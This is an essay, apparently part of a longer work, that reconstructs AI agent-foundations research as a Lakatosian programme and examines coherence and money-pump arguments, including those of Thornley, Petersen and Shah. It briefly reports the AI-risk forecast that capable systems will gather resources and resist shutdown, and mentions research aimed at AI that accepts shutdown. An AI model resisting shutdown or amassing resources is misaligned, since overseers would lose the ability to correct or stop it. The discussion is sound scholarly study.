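# Agent foundations reconstructed as a Lakatosian research programme

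## What is a research programme, and what is agent foundations?

Agent foundations is a small field of mathematical and philosophical research into what agents are. An agent is, roughly, any system that pursues goals. The field's members expect advanced AI systems to be powerful agents, and they doubt that anyone can make such systems safe without a theory of what an agent is. The field developed in the 2010s around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. The field's researchers now work in several small groups or alone.

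Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, held that the unit to judge in science is usually a research programme, not a single theory. A research programme is a series of theories that share certain central claims and a way of developing them. Describing agent foundations as a programme in his sense means asking which claims its researchers hold fixed, which they revise when something goes wrong, how they choose their next problem, and whether the revisions have led to new knowledge.

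### Why a failed prediction settles so little

Lakatos started from the work of Karl Popper (1902–1994), who held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. On this view, a good scientist names that observation in advance and gives up the theory if it occurs. Lakatos objected that this rule condemns much of the best science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives two of his examples from astronomy. If the Earth goes round the sun, nearer stars should appear to shift slightly against farther ones over a year. Copernicus published his system in 1543, but nobody detected the shift until 1838, long after astronomers had accepted that the Earth moves. Similarly, Mercury's orbit slowly rotates in a way that Newton's mechanics could not account for. Astronomers knew this for decades but kept Newton's theory until Einstein offered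 a better one. Lakatos thought they were right to wait, even though Newton turned out to be wrong. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), Lakatos added that the moon's motion contradicted Newton's theory from the day it was published.

The reason for all this tolerance is logical. Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation do not by themselves imply that any planet will be anywhere tonight. To get a prediction, an astronomer must add the masses, positions and speeds of the known bodies, a theory of how the atmosphere bends light, and the assumption that no other heavy body is nearby. Let H stand for the laws, A for everything that the astronomer adds, and O for the observation that follows. A failed prediction then has this form:

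1. If H and A are both true, then O.
2. O is false.
3. Therefore H and A are not both true.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that some part of the combination is false, not which part. The French physicist Pierre Duhem had made this point in 1906. The scientist can therefore choose which part to reject, and Lakatos's contribution was to describe how good scientists make that choice and to propose a standard for judging the results.

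### The four parts of a programme

The case of Uranus illustrates these parts. William Herschel discovered the planet in 1781, and by the 1840s it had strayed measurably from the path astronomers had calculated. One or two of them wondered whether gravity might behave differently so far from the sun. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge, working independently, supposed instead that the list of known planets was incomplete and that an unseen body was pulling on Uranus. They calculated the body's mass and orbit from the disturbance. In September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin observatory, searched where Le Verrier had told him to and found Neptune within about a degree of the predicted position.

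The hard core of the Newtonian programme consists of the laws of motion and gravitation, which its researchers have decided not to give up when a prediction fails. Instead they change the protective belt, the auxiliary hypotheses that link the hard core to observation, such as the list of planets, their masses and the theory of atmospheric refraction. Lakatos called the rule of blaming the belt rather than the hard core the negative heuristic. The positive heuristic is a looser set of hints about which problem to attack next and how to refine the belt. One such hint is to look for another body when a planet strays from its predicted path. Another example is Newton's planned sequence of increasingly realistic models of the solar system. The auxiliary hypotheses make the hard core testable, but they also shield it from refutation.

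The method puts a condition on repairs so that it doesn't simply license stubbornness. A programme is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some novel fact, and empirically progressive if observation confirms at least some of those predictions. It is progressive only if it is both; otherwise it is degenerating. Le Verrier's repair to reconcile Newton's theory with the orbit of Uranus met both conditions, because it also predicted where observers would find a new planet, Neptune. In 1859 he tried the same repair on Mercury and proposed another unseen planet, close to the sun. Observers searched for decades, but it was not there. His proposal was theoretically progressive but failed empirically, although the hard core and the heuristic were the same ones that had led to Neptune. In 1857 the naturalist Philip Gosse reconciled the fossils with a recent creation by supposing that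 God had made the rocks with the fossils already in them. That supposition has no further consequences anybody could check, so it is not even theoretically progressive.

Lakatos did not require a confirmed prediction at every step. He argued that young programmes deserve leniency because they may need decades to get off the ground, and that scientists can honestly stay with a degenerating programme as long as they keep a public record of its failures. His friend and critic Paul Feyerabend asked why scientists who are allowed to wait should not wait a little longer, and Lakatos could not give a time limit. Judgements about programmes can also turn out to be wrong. In 1974 his pupil Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that the programme explaining group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later, according to the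 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Flynn reported large rises in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme moved ahead of its rival. Such judgements therefore describe a programme's present condition and may need to be revised.

### What makes a fact novel

The standard depends on what "novel" means, and *On Novel Facts* (Carrier, 1988) traces the years of dispute among Lakatos's followers over the word. Lakatos at first meant a fact that nobody expected and that accepted knowledge made improbable. That is too strict, because Newton would get no credit for deriving Kepler's laws, nor Einstein for explaining the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, since astronomers already knew those facts. But if any new explanation of an old fact counts, the standard is worthless, since a sufficiently inventive person can invent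 an explanation for anything.

In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed a middle position, in which a fact is novel with respect to a hypothesis if it was not part of the problem the hypothesis was constructed to solve. John Worrall later summarised this as the rule that nobody may use the same fact both to build a theory and to support it. Zahar's amendment lets already known facts count as support, provided that the theory implies them without having been designed to.

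Alan Musgrave objected in 1974 that the amendment makes evidence depend on biography, since two scientists who reached the same theory by different routes could get different amounts of support from the same facts. Carrier gives the example of Lavoisier's theory of combustion. Historians disagree about whether it originated in the effervescence of metal ores, the weight that metals gain when they burn, or the composition of acids, and the list of supporting facts changes with each account. Zahar's main example has the same problem. He counted Mercury in Einstein's favour because Einstein had not been trying to explain it, but Einstein had written to a friend as early as 1907 that he hoped to do so. Worrall's later version handles such cases better because it asks whether the theory follows from the programme's own heuristic, rather than what the scientist had in mind. Mercury still counts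 on that version, because general relativity contains no quantity that Einstein adjusted to fit it.

Because the results of agent foundations are mostly theorems, it makes sense to keep both of the remaining ideas about novelty. On this definition, a novel fact is a result that no rival predicts and that either was previously unknown or was not what the researchers built the programme to explain.

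### Rational reconstruction

Anyone who uses Lakatos's categories also takes on his unusual way of writing history, rational reconstruction. The historian starts with a problem as it appeared to the people who faced it, adds a theory of what it is reasonable to do, and presents as much of the story as possible as a series of reasoned responses to problems. Lakatos called this internal history. Whatever cannot be explained this way belongs to external history. His example was the disappearance of Mendelian genetics from Soviet Russia, which resulted from Stalin's favour towards the agronomist Trofim Lysenko rather than from scientific evidence.

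The boundary depends on how one states the problem. Descartes held that a swirling fluid carries the planets round the sun, which is a fairly reasonable answer to the question of how the planets move. It is a far more reasonable answer if one must also not contradict the Church's teaching that the Earth stands still, since Descartes defined motion relative to surrounding matter and the Earth is at rest relative to the fluid around it.

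Lakatos was sometimes careless with historical facts. He told his radio audience that Edmond Halley had calculated the return of his comet to the minute, seventy-two years ahead. Halley published his prediction in 1705 and gave little more than the year, 1758. Alexis Clairaut and two collaborators later calculated a date for the comet's closest approach to the sun, and they missed by about a month. The prediction was still a triumph, but Lakatos's version supports his philosophy better than the true one does, and critics complained that he was letting philosophy fabricate its own examples. Schindler's *Beyond footnotes* defends the principle behind his approach. On Schindler's reading, Lakatos wanted a theory of method to make as many historical facts as possible rationally explicable, without pretending that it could explain them all. That is a fair aim, and it requires a reconstruction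 of agent foundations to be faithful to what its researchers wrote and when they wrote it.

### Agent foundations

In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair (2023), an independent researcher, compares the field's goal to Newton's *Principia* and to the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a simple abstract machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Newton's work let physicists answer questions about moving bodies, and Turing's let mathematicians prove that no computer will ever solve certain problems. Altair hopes for a definition of an agent that would be similarly useful, and he acknowledges that the foundations do not exist yet.

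Altair's questions begin with optimization, which he defines as steering a system's state into a small part of all the states it could be in. He asks whether a ball rolling to the bottom of a hill, a cap keeping water in a bottle, and evolution producing eyes each count as optimization, and how strongly each optimizes. He also asks whether someone could inspect a trained machine-learning system and establish that it contains an agent, and whether a system that succeeds in many different worlds must build a model of the world it is in. Altair notes that his colleagues work in different directions. Some work out what an ideal agent should do, some try to characterise which systems are agents, and some look for agents that are safe or limited by design.

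One piece of mathematics turns up nearly everywhere in this work. The expected utility of an action is the value of each of its possible outcomes multiplied by the probability of that outcome, summed over the outcomes:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is the action, o ranges over the outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent does a, and U(o) is a number for how much the agent values o. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a bridge or take the ring road. If it crosses the bridge, it has a 90% chance of arriving early, which it values at 10, and a 10% chance of getting stuck, which it values at −20. The bridge is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. The ring road is certain to get it there on time, which it values at 6. A robot that maximizes expected utility therefore crosses the bridge. If the chance of getting stuck were 20%, the bridge would be worth 8 − 4 = 4, and the robot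 should take the ring road. The utilities matter only in relation to one another, so doubling them all and adding five would not change the robot's choices. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this picture of rational choice its standard form in the 1940s, and Altair lists their model among the core framings for his work.

In December 2014 MIRI published a technical agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, later retitled to include the phrase "Agent Foundations". The agenda called for theories of how an agent should model a world that contains it, how it should make decisions, how it should reason about mathematical claims that it has not yet proved or refuted, and how it could trust a successor smarter than itself. In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant recast these problems in "Embedded Agency", an illustrated series of essays about agents that are part of the world they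 reason about. In its December 2020 strategy update, MIRI conceded that a separate and mostly unpublished line of research, begun in 2017, had largely failed; the agent foundations work continued alongside it. In its January 2024 update, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and later that year the agent foundations team left the institute.

Whether that last episode belongs to internal or external history depends on what problem the programme is trying to solve. MIRI's leaders judged that research on aligning AI was very unlikely to succeed in time; they did not announce that a theorem had failed. The deadline is an outside circumstance if the problem is to understand agents, but it is part of the problem if the problem is to understand them before others build dangerous ones, much as the Church's doctrine was part of Descartes's problem.

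The field has since dispersed but is still active. *Theory*, one page of an online survey of AI safety research, lists ten papers under agent foundations. It lists as separate agendas the study of agents that modify themselves (four papers), a theory of how different minds come to share concepts (ten), and a "learning-theoretic" theory of agents meant to cover both humans and AIs (six). In December 2025, *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2025) invited applications for a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on March 2–6, 2026, with about 35 places. It was to be the third in its series. Iliad, the organiser, listed the topics as decision theory, learning theory, abstractions and world models, causality, logical induction and bounded optimality. Iliad also planned an August gathering of 150 to 200 people in Berkeley on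 the mathematics of alignment, with agent foundations as one subject among several. The conference topics could belong to one programme with a broad protective belt or to half a dozen separate programmes.

### Three tests for a hard-core claim

No canonical Lakatosian account of agent foundations exists, so any reconstruction of it needs an argument. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) gives such an account of its authors' own discipline, which uses artificial neural networks to model the brain. These networks can misclassify an image after tiny changes that do not fool people. A strict Popperian would call the networks refuted as models of vision. Doerig and colleagues treat the failure as a sign that present networks lack some mechanism, and they keep the programme's core, which is the use of neural networks as a language for stating theories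 about the brain. They find the programme highly progressive, and they may be right. But a language cannot be false in the way that the law of gravitation can, so a core of that sort is suspiciously easy to defend. Anyone who reconstructs agent foundations will also be tempted to choose a core that is too easy to defend.

Two further worries are more basic. The first is that agent foundations may have no hard core to protect, since Altair calls the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers do not yet understand even their basic objects of study. Lakatos thought, however, that a hard core forms slowly, by trial and error, so a young field may have one that is only partly formed. The second is that the field may have no failed predictions to respond to, since Altair doubts that experiments have much of a role in the work. But Lakatos's earlier writing on mathematics suggests that a counterexample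 can take the place of a failed prediction. Euler conjectured that the number of corners of a solid, minus its edges, plus its faces, is always 2. A cube with a cubical hollow inside it gives 4, and mathematicians kept the conjecture but revised the definition of the solids to which it applies. Lakatos later judged Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic to be a degenerating programme, even though it predicted no observations at all.

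Researchers rarely announce which of their claims they have put beyond revision. It has to be inferred from their conduct, and three tests make the inference less arbitrary:

1. *The sharing test.* Every version of the programme contains the claim.
2. *The deflection test.* When something goes wrong, the programme's defenders put the blame elsewhere.
3. *The exit test.* Someone who drops the claim has left the programme.

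Newton's law of gravitation passes all three tests. Every version of his astronomy contains it, Le Verrier defended it when the observed orbits of Uranus and Mercury didn't match predictions, and nobody regards Einstein's theory, which replaced it, as another version of Newton's. "Uranus is the outermost planet" passes the sharing test for the decades before 1846 but fails the deflection test, because astronomers gave it up at the first serious trouble. Arithmetic passes all three, but it would pass for Newton's rivals too, so the tests are useful only for claims that some rival might deny.

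They also take some judgement to apply. In 1747 Clairaut proposed adding a term to the law of gravitation to account for the moon's motion. He withdrew the proposal in 1749, when a better calculation removed the discrepancy, and it would be silly to say that he had spent those two years outside the Newtonian programme. Someone can also neglect a claim without dropping it. Altair leaves decision theory to others because it has never much interested him, but he still counts it among the field's core topics. The exit test applies to someone who denies a claim and builds on the denial.

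## What do coherence arguments prove, and can they be the hard core?

A hard core must consist of claims, because researchers can only protect claims. The expected utility formula therefore cannot be the hard core by itself, though it is the obvious candidate because it appears nearly everywhere in the field's work. From early on, the field's founders repeatedly argued that sufficiently capable AI systems will behave as if they maximized expected utility. They supported this claim with a coherence argument, meant to show that a trader could lead any agent that behaves otherwise into an avoidable loss. The argument combines a theorem from the 1940s, a thought experiment about trading, and a prediction about machines, and much of the dispute over it comes from failing to distinguish the three.

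### The axioms and the theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns an agent's preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one entry. The theorem has four conditions, the axioms:

1. *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. *Transitivity.* If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
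3. *Independence.* If the agent prefers X to Y, then it prefers a gamble on X to a gamble on Y whenever the two gambles have the same odds and the same consolation prize.
4. *Continuity.* If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u.

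The utilities are derived from the preferences. Suppose the delivery robot is again choosing between the bridge and the ring road, and we set the utility of arriving early at 1 and of getting stuck at 0. We then vary the chance of getting stuck on the bridge until the robot is indifferent between the two routes. If its chance of arriving early by the bridge is then 26 in 30, arriving on time by the ring road has a utility of 26/30, or about 0.87. (These are the earlier utilities of 10, −20 and 6 on a different scale.) Continuity guarantees that such a point of indifference exists. Independence guarantees that the robot's choices stay the same when 0.87 replaces "on time" inside any larger gamble.

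An agent therefore has a utility function to maximize only if it satisfies the axioms, and it then maximizes that function whether or not it calculates anything. The theorem does not involve money, losses or intelligence.

### A money pump

The money pump links cyclic preferences to losses. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar each time to swap an item for one it prefers. It starts with A and $99. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, and finally A for B and a dollar. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with A again, but only $96. After 33 rounds it has A and no money, although it could have kept A and the $99 by refusing to trade. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives the example of a dean who sells a new professor one contract after another at $20 a swap, until the professor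 has his original contract and is $60 poorer.

Gustafsson thinks this version is weak, because the victim never looks ahead. Suppose the agent knows that there will be exactly three offers. It can work backwards from the last one, where it would swap B for A. Accepting the second offer would then leave it with A and three dollars poorer, while refusing would leave it with C and one dollar poorer. It prefers C, so it would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore amounts to buying C for a dollar, which the agent is happy to do, and it has not paid for anything it could have had for free.

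A different sequence of offers costs even this agent money. The trader first offers to go away for a dollar, leaving the agent with A. If the agent refuses, the trader will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if it refuses that too, to swap A for C at no charge. The agent knows that it would accept C at the last offer, so its choice at the second offer is between B and C, and it would take B. Refusing to pay at the start therefore means ending up with B. The agent would rather have A and be a dollar poorer, so it pays to protect itself from its own later choices, even though it could keep A for free by refusing all three offers.

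### From the pump to a prediction

In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this kind of reasoning to self-improving AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, took it up. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, quotes Yudkowsky's short version, that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent". Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

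1. An agent whose preferences violate any of the axioms is open to a sure loss.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems will not be open to sure losses.
3. Therefore sufficiently capable AI systems will satisfy the axioms, and so will behave as if they maximized expected utility.

Writers on AI risk usually add that such systems will pursue goals in the ordinary sense, gather resources and resist shutdown.

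### Is there a theorem about sure loss?

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems cited for the premise about sure loss and found that none of them implies it. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Leonard Savage's later version, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, involves losses. Dutch book arguments do. An agent that is 60% confident of rain and 60% confident of no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, so it spends $1.20 to collect $1. But this constrains only the agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Some commenters thought Thornley was quarrelling over a word. He replied that the premise would still be false however they used the term "coherence theorem".

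The Complete Class Theorem, which Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, comes closest to showing that an agent must maximize expected utility or be dominated. Suppose one policy yields 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, a second yields 0 and 10, and a third yields 4 on either. Neither of the first two beats the third on both kinds of day, but tossing a coin between them does, because it yields an average of 5 on each. The third policy is also not the best at any probability of rain, since one of the others always has an expected value of at least 5. The theorem generalizes this result. A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every state a probability above zero. But the example starts with numerical payoffs, and anyone who can supply them has already assumed that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

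Thornley makes the more ambitious claim that no argument from sure loss can establish Completeness. An agent may lack a preference between two things because it is indifferent, in which case any small improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. Someone indifferent between two piles of ten dollars will take whichever pile gets an eleventh. But someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album will probably still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this second kind of missing preference a preferential gap. Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. No utility function represents these preferences, because B would need the same utility as both A and A+, although A+ must have more than A.

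This agent can be exploited, but its preferences don't compel it to make the trades that exploit it. Suppose it holds A+ and a trader offers B. The agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer A+ to B. The trader then offers A for B, and the agent may accept again, since it doesn't prefer B to A. It has now lost a dollar for nothing. Thornley describes a policy that prevents this loss, under which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up A+, the agent keeps B and refuses A. Refusing A doesn't conflict with its preferences, because it doesn't prefer A to B.

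The policy works for longer sequences of trades if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Such an agent gives something up only when at least one of the options ahead is no worse than what it gives up, so it never has to act against a preference to follow the policy. If it doesn't know what offers are coming or can't reason backwards from them, we can blame the loss on that instead of on its preferences.

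### Can a better pump close the gap?

One defender of coherence arguments claimed that the dollar-a-trade pump establishes Transitivity, because wherever the agent has no preference between two goods, the trader can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a cycle. Thornley answered that his policy blocks the swaps, and that the pump rules out only cycles, which is less than Transitivity requires. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C has intransitive preferences that contain no cycle. Another commenter found a pump for this case, in which the agent pays a dollar to trade C for B, pays another to trade B for A, and then accepts C plus a dollar in exchange for A, ending up with C and a dollar less. Thornley conceded the point for indifference but not for an agent with a preferential gap between A and C, which can avoid the loss if it knows the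 offers in advance. The defender also objected that a rock is just as hard to exploit, since it has no preferences at all. That comparison fails because an observer can describe a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete, and because an agent with gaps can be arbitrarily good at getting the things it does prefer.

Gustafsson has a pump for Completeness that compels the agent at the step that matters. Suppose that a difference of a dollar or two does not close the gap between A and B. The agent holds A, and the trader makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as the agent accepts one:

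1. Keep A and pay $1.
2. Keep A and pay $2.
3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for B and pay $1.

If the agent refuses all four offers, it keeps A for free. But at the fourth offer it might either keep A or take B minus $1. Refusing the third offer therefore risks ending with B minus $1 and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to B, so a cautious agent accepts B. This means its choice at the second offer is between A minus $2 and B, and again it might go either way. Refusing the first offer therefore risks ending with A minus $2 and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to A minus $1, so it pays the dollar.

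The result depends on Decision-Tree Separability, Gustafsson's name for the assumption that options an agent can no longer reach have no bearing on what it is rational to choose now. Thornley's policy is designed to break this rule. An agent that has refused to pay $1 can't then pay $2, because it has already turned down something better. Likewise, if it refuses B, it must also refuse B minus a dollar, so it ends with A or B and has paid nothing. Gustafsson regards an abandoned option as a sunk cost. That is a good reason to ignore the past when the agent prefers one of the remaining options. Here it has no such preference, and it is hard to see what it loses by letting its history decide.

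Gustafsson is also answering a different question, about what rationality requires. For that purpose, one possible situation in which an agent's preferences lead to a sure loss is enough, however unlikely the situation. He states that he does not assume that money pumps are likely to arise or that acyclic preferences are useful, but a forecast about AI systems needs assumptions of that kind. His pumps for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all presuppose Completeness, and the one for Continuity is not quite a pump. It shows that an agent that violates Continuity in one way will pay a penny to avoid a tiny risk of some bad outcome, and would pay the same penny if the risk were a thousand times smaller. That may be foolish, but the agent does get a small reduction in risk for its penny.

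Philosophers are still extending the method. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, consider an agent that prefers known odds to unknown ones. For the same prize, it would rather bet on heads than on drawing a red ball from an urn of unknown mixture, and rather on tails than on black. Suppose it is about to learn whether the coin and the ball match, meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, bets on heads and red pay the same, as do bets on tails and black, so both preferences disappear. If they don't match, red pays exactly when tails does, and black exactly when heads does. If the agent then likes tails at least as much as heads, it no longer prefers heads to red. If it likes heads at least as much as tails, it no longer prefers tails to black. Either way, it now has a preference that it knows it will give up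 whatever it learns, and Elga and Gustafsson use this to construct a sure loss. Their proof is short and general, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

One reply came from John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment who had once agreed with Thornley's side. In 2019 he described an agent that keeps anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom when it has mushroom. Its preferences are incomplete, and he saw nothing wrong with them. One can picture such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto. In *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell in 2023, Wentworth changed his mind and credited Nate Soares of MIRI with persuading him that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies.

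Suppose the first subagent values mushroom at 2, anchovy at 1 and pepperoni at 3, and the second values them at 1, 3 and 2. The agent has mushroom and can get pepperoni only by first swapping to anchovy. The first subagent vetoes that swap, so the agent keeps mushroom, although both subagents prefer pepperoni. They would do better to agree in advance to permit both swaps, and enough agreements of this kind would amount to complete preferences.

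Thornley answers that the vetoes cause this loss because the committee considers one trade at a time. A committee that compares whole sequences of trades would rule out any sequence that leaves every member worse off, then choose freely among the rest. It would end with anchovy or pepperoni and still have no preference between them. Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which trades will come up. Thornley replied that they can assign probabilities to future offers and treat a trade as a gamble over what it might lead to. That seems right in principle, though the agent then needs a good model of its future opportunities.

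Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned Thornley's position into theorems. His rule has the agent discard any available plan that is strictly worse than another, then pick any surviving plan that was not strictly worse than any plan available earlier. He proves that an agent following the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and he extends the result to uncertain events. He then asks whether the agent's successive choices would gradually commit it to a complete ranking, which he calls trammelling. Once a mule that cannot compare hay with water starts walking towards one of them, an observer can predict where it will stop, but the mule picked its direction arbitrarily, so the prediction reveals no preference. For agents that face options they had never considered, Petersen proves that no completion occurs unless new options appear, and that even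 then its extent is permanently limited.

He does not show that such an agent would resist becoming complete. Thornley, who hopes to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that accept shutdown, admits that an agent might not object to acquiring a preference where it had a gap, since its new choices would not look worse to it than its old ones. Avoiding sure loss therefore does not require Completeness, but an agent that avoids sure loss may still lose its gaps.

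### Will capable systems remove their incoherence?

Even if an agent's preferences expose it to a sure loss, something must still change them. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, identifies three ways this could happen. The agent may revise its own preferences, its designers or its training may make it more coherent, or more coherent agents may outcompete it. She imagines a software assistant that signs its owner up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it had at $5. If the assistant values money and can examine its own habits, it has a reason to change them, and its owner has a similar reason to change the assistant.

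Grace calls this a force and does not claim to know how strong it is. People have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and they still violate Independence in an experiment by the economist Maurice Allais. Many prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first choice implies 0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second implies the reverse.

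A capable system may also have reasons to keep some of its incoherence. Suppose a company board has three members, and Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many boards still decide by majority despite fierce competition between companies. To exploit such a board, a trader would need to know its preferences and control the plans it cares about. Such a trader could probably lie or make threats instead, and satisfying the axioms would not protect the board from either. Coherence also takes computation, since finding the action with the highest expected utility is intractable in a finely described world.

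Self-modification has another drawback. An AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must leave one of those preferences out of any coherent successor. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to replace C with A, which its creator considers a change for the worse.

A better argument for this premise does not involve traders. A system that carries out a long and complicated project has to keep thousands of actions aimed at the same result, and it will fail if its actions undo one another. Long projects are far more common than money pumps, so they are a more plausible source of pressure toward coherence. However, this pressure produces coherence only about the project and only while the project lasts, which is much less than a ranking of every lottery. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that the pressure may be too weak to matter and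 that it applies only to things that already have preferences. Researchers have begun to measure how coherent the choices of language models are, so the question can be studied without relying on analogies.

### What would the conclusion rule out?

Even if both premises are true, it is unclear what we would learn about a machine from knowing that it maximizes expected utility. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Take any policy π, meaning a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of the world. Define U as 1 for every history in which the agent always does what π prescribes, and 0 for every other history. An agent following π then has an expected utility of 1, the highest possible. Grace gives the example of a creature that lies on the ground and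 twitches, which may want exactly those twitches in that order.

Under the same construction, the victim of the money pump need not be irrational, since they may have wanted to hold A, C, B and A in turn and thought $3 a fair price. People often have preferences of this kind. For example, a traveller can reasonably pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home.

Defenders of the coherence argument therefore face a dilemma. If an outcome is something simple, such as holding A, trading in a circle is a sure loss, and Transitivity rules out some behaviour. If an outcome can be a whole history, no series of trades is a sure loss, and Transitivity rules out nothing. Gustafsson avoids the problem by counting two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. His principle doesn't help predict what a machine will do, because that depends on what the machine will in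 fact care about.

*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* broadly agrees with Shah. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts his reasoning as technically sound but finds that he has missed a connection between coherence and goals. Grace proposes such a connection. She grants that a coherent agent could logically behave in any way, but she thinks that the pressure towards coherence makes some behaviours much more likely than others. She also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent. Two couples sit in parked cars, one enjoying the view and the other arguing about whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are still, but the second will probably move once the couple agree. Similarly, an agent that trades a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on a price of about twelve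 than to start valuing some exact sequence of trades.

Others argue from training. A learning process that scores a system on its results will penalize paths that run in circles, so it will not produce a system that values circles for their own sake. This is a good reason to expect that kind of training to produce goal-directed machines, but it rests mostly on the premise about training and depends little on the theorem. Shah himself thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems, and denies only that the mathematics shows it.

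### The bridge claim and the three tests

Like arithmetic, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem cannot serve as a hard core, because no observation of an agent could refute it and researchers in any rival programme are free to use it. A counterexample can still show that people have claimed more than the mathematics proves, as Thornley's did. His example of an agent with incomplete preferences over an egg and an album refutes the conjecture that any agent safe from sure loss maximizes expected utility, much as the hollow cube refuted Euler's conjecture about polyhedra. The natural repair, as in geometry, is to narrow the conjecture, here to agents with complete preferences. This leaves open whether future AI systems will have complete preferences.

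Researchers could protect the bridge claim that real, capable AI systems will come to satisfy the theorem's conditions. Observations do bear on this claim. If someone found a very capable system with cyclic preferences, a defender would have to explain the finding or give up the claim. The defender could blame many auxiliary assumptions, for example by arguing that the system was not yet capable enough or that the experimenters had misdescribed the outcomes it cared about.

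The bridge claim does fairly well on the deflection test. When critics pointed out that people are incoherent, defenders could answer that the pressure on people has been weak. When Thornley gave his counterexample, defenders said his decision trees were too small to resemble the world, or that an agent with one gap hardly differs from a maximizer. When Shah gave his, they said training would never select such utility functions. In each case, defenders could keep the claim and change something around it, as Le Verrier did with Uranus. Grace is a partial exception, since she defends the weaker claim that there is pressure toward coherence.

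The claim fails the sharing test. Between 2019 and 2023, while working on agent foundations, Wentworth published a theory of agents that did not satisfy Completeness. Altair's questions about which physical systems contain agents do not presuppose the claim either. The disputants do share a weaker claim, that a capable agent will not follow a plan it can see is worse than another by its own standards. Petersen builds this requirement into his rule, and Thornley designed his policy to meet it. But the weaker claim does not imply that the agent has a utility function.

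The exit test gives a similar result. Thornley and Petersen both deny the bridge claim and build on that denial. If the claim were the hard core, they would be founding a rival programme. Instead, Thornley and Wentworth argue about the same decision trees in the same forums, and Petersen thanks both of them for comments on his drafts. Shah has described himself as outside the MIRI camp, but this claim is unlikely to be the reason, since he too expects goal-directed machines.

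The claim's function also suggests that it belongs in the protective belt. It links a model of ideal agents to observable machines, and Lakatos's scheme puts such links there. Its counterpart in Newton's programme is the list of known planets, which astronomers defended until they had to revise it.

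## Is the ideal expected-utility agent the hard core?

The bridge claim belongs in the protective belt, but the ideal agent itself might still be the hard core. Researchers in agent foundations might revise their forecasts about machines to keep the ideal. Judging this requires an exact description of the ideal agent. Marcus Hutter, then at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, published one in 2000 and later named the agent AIXI.

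### AIXI

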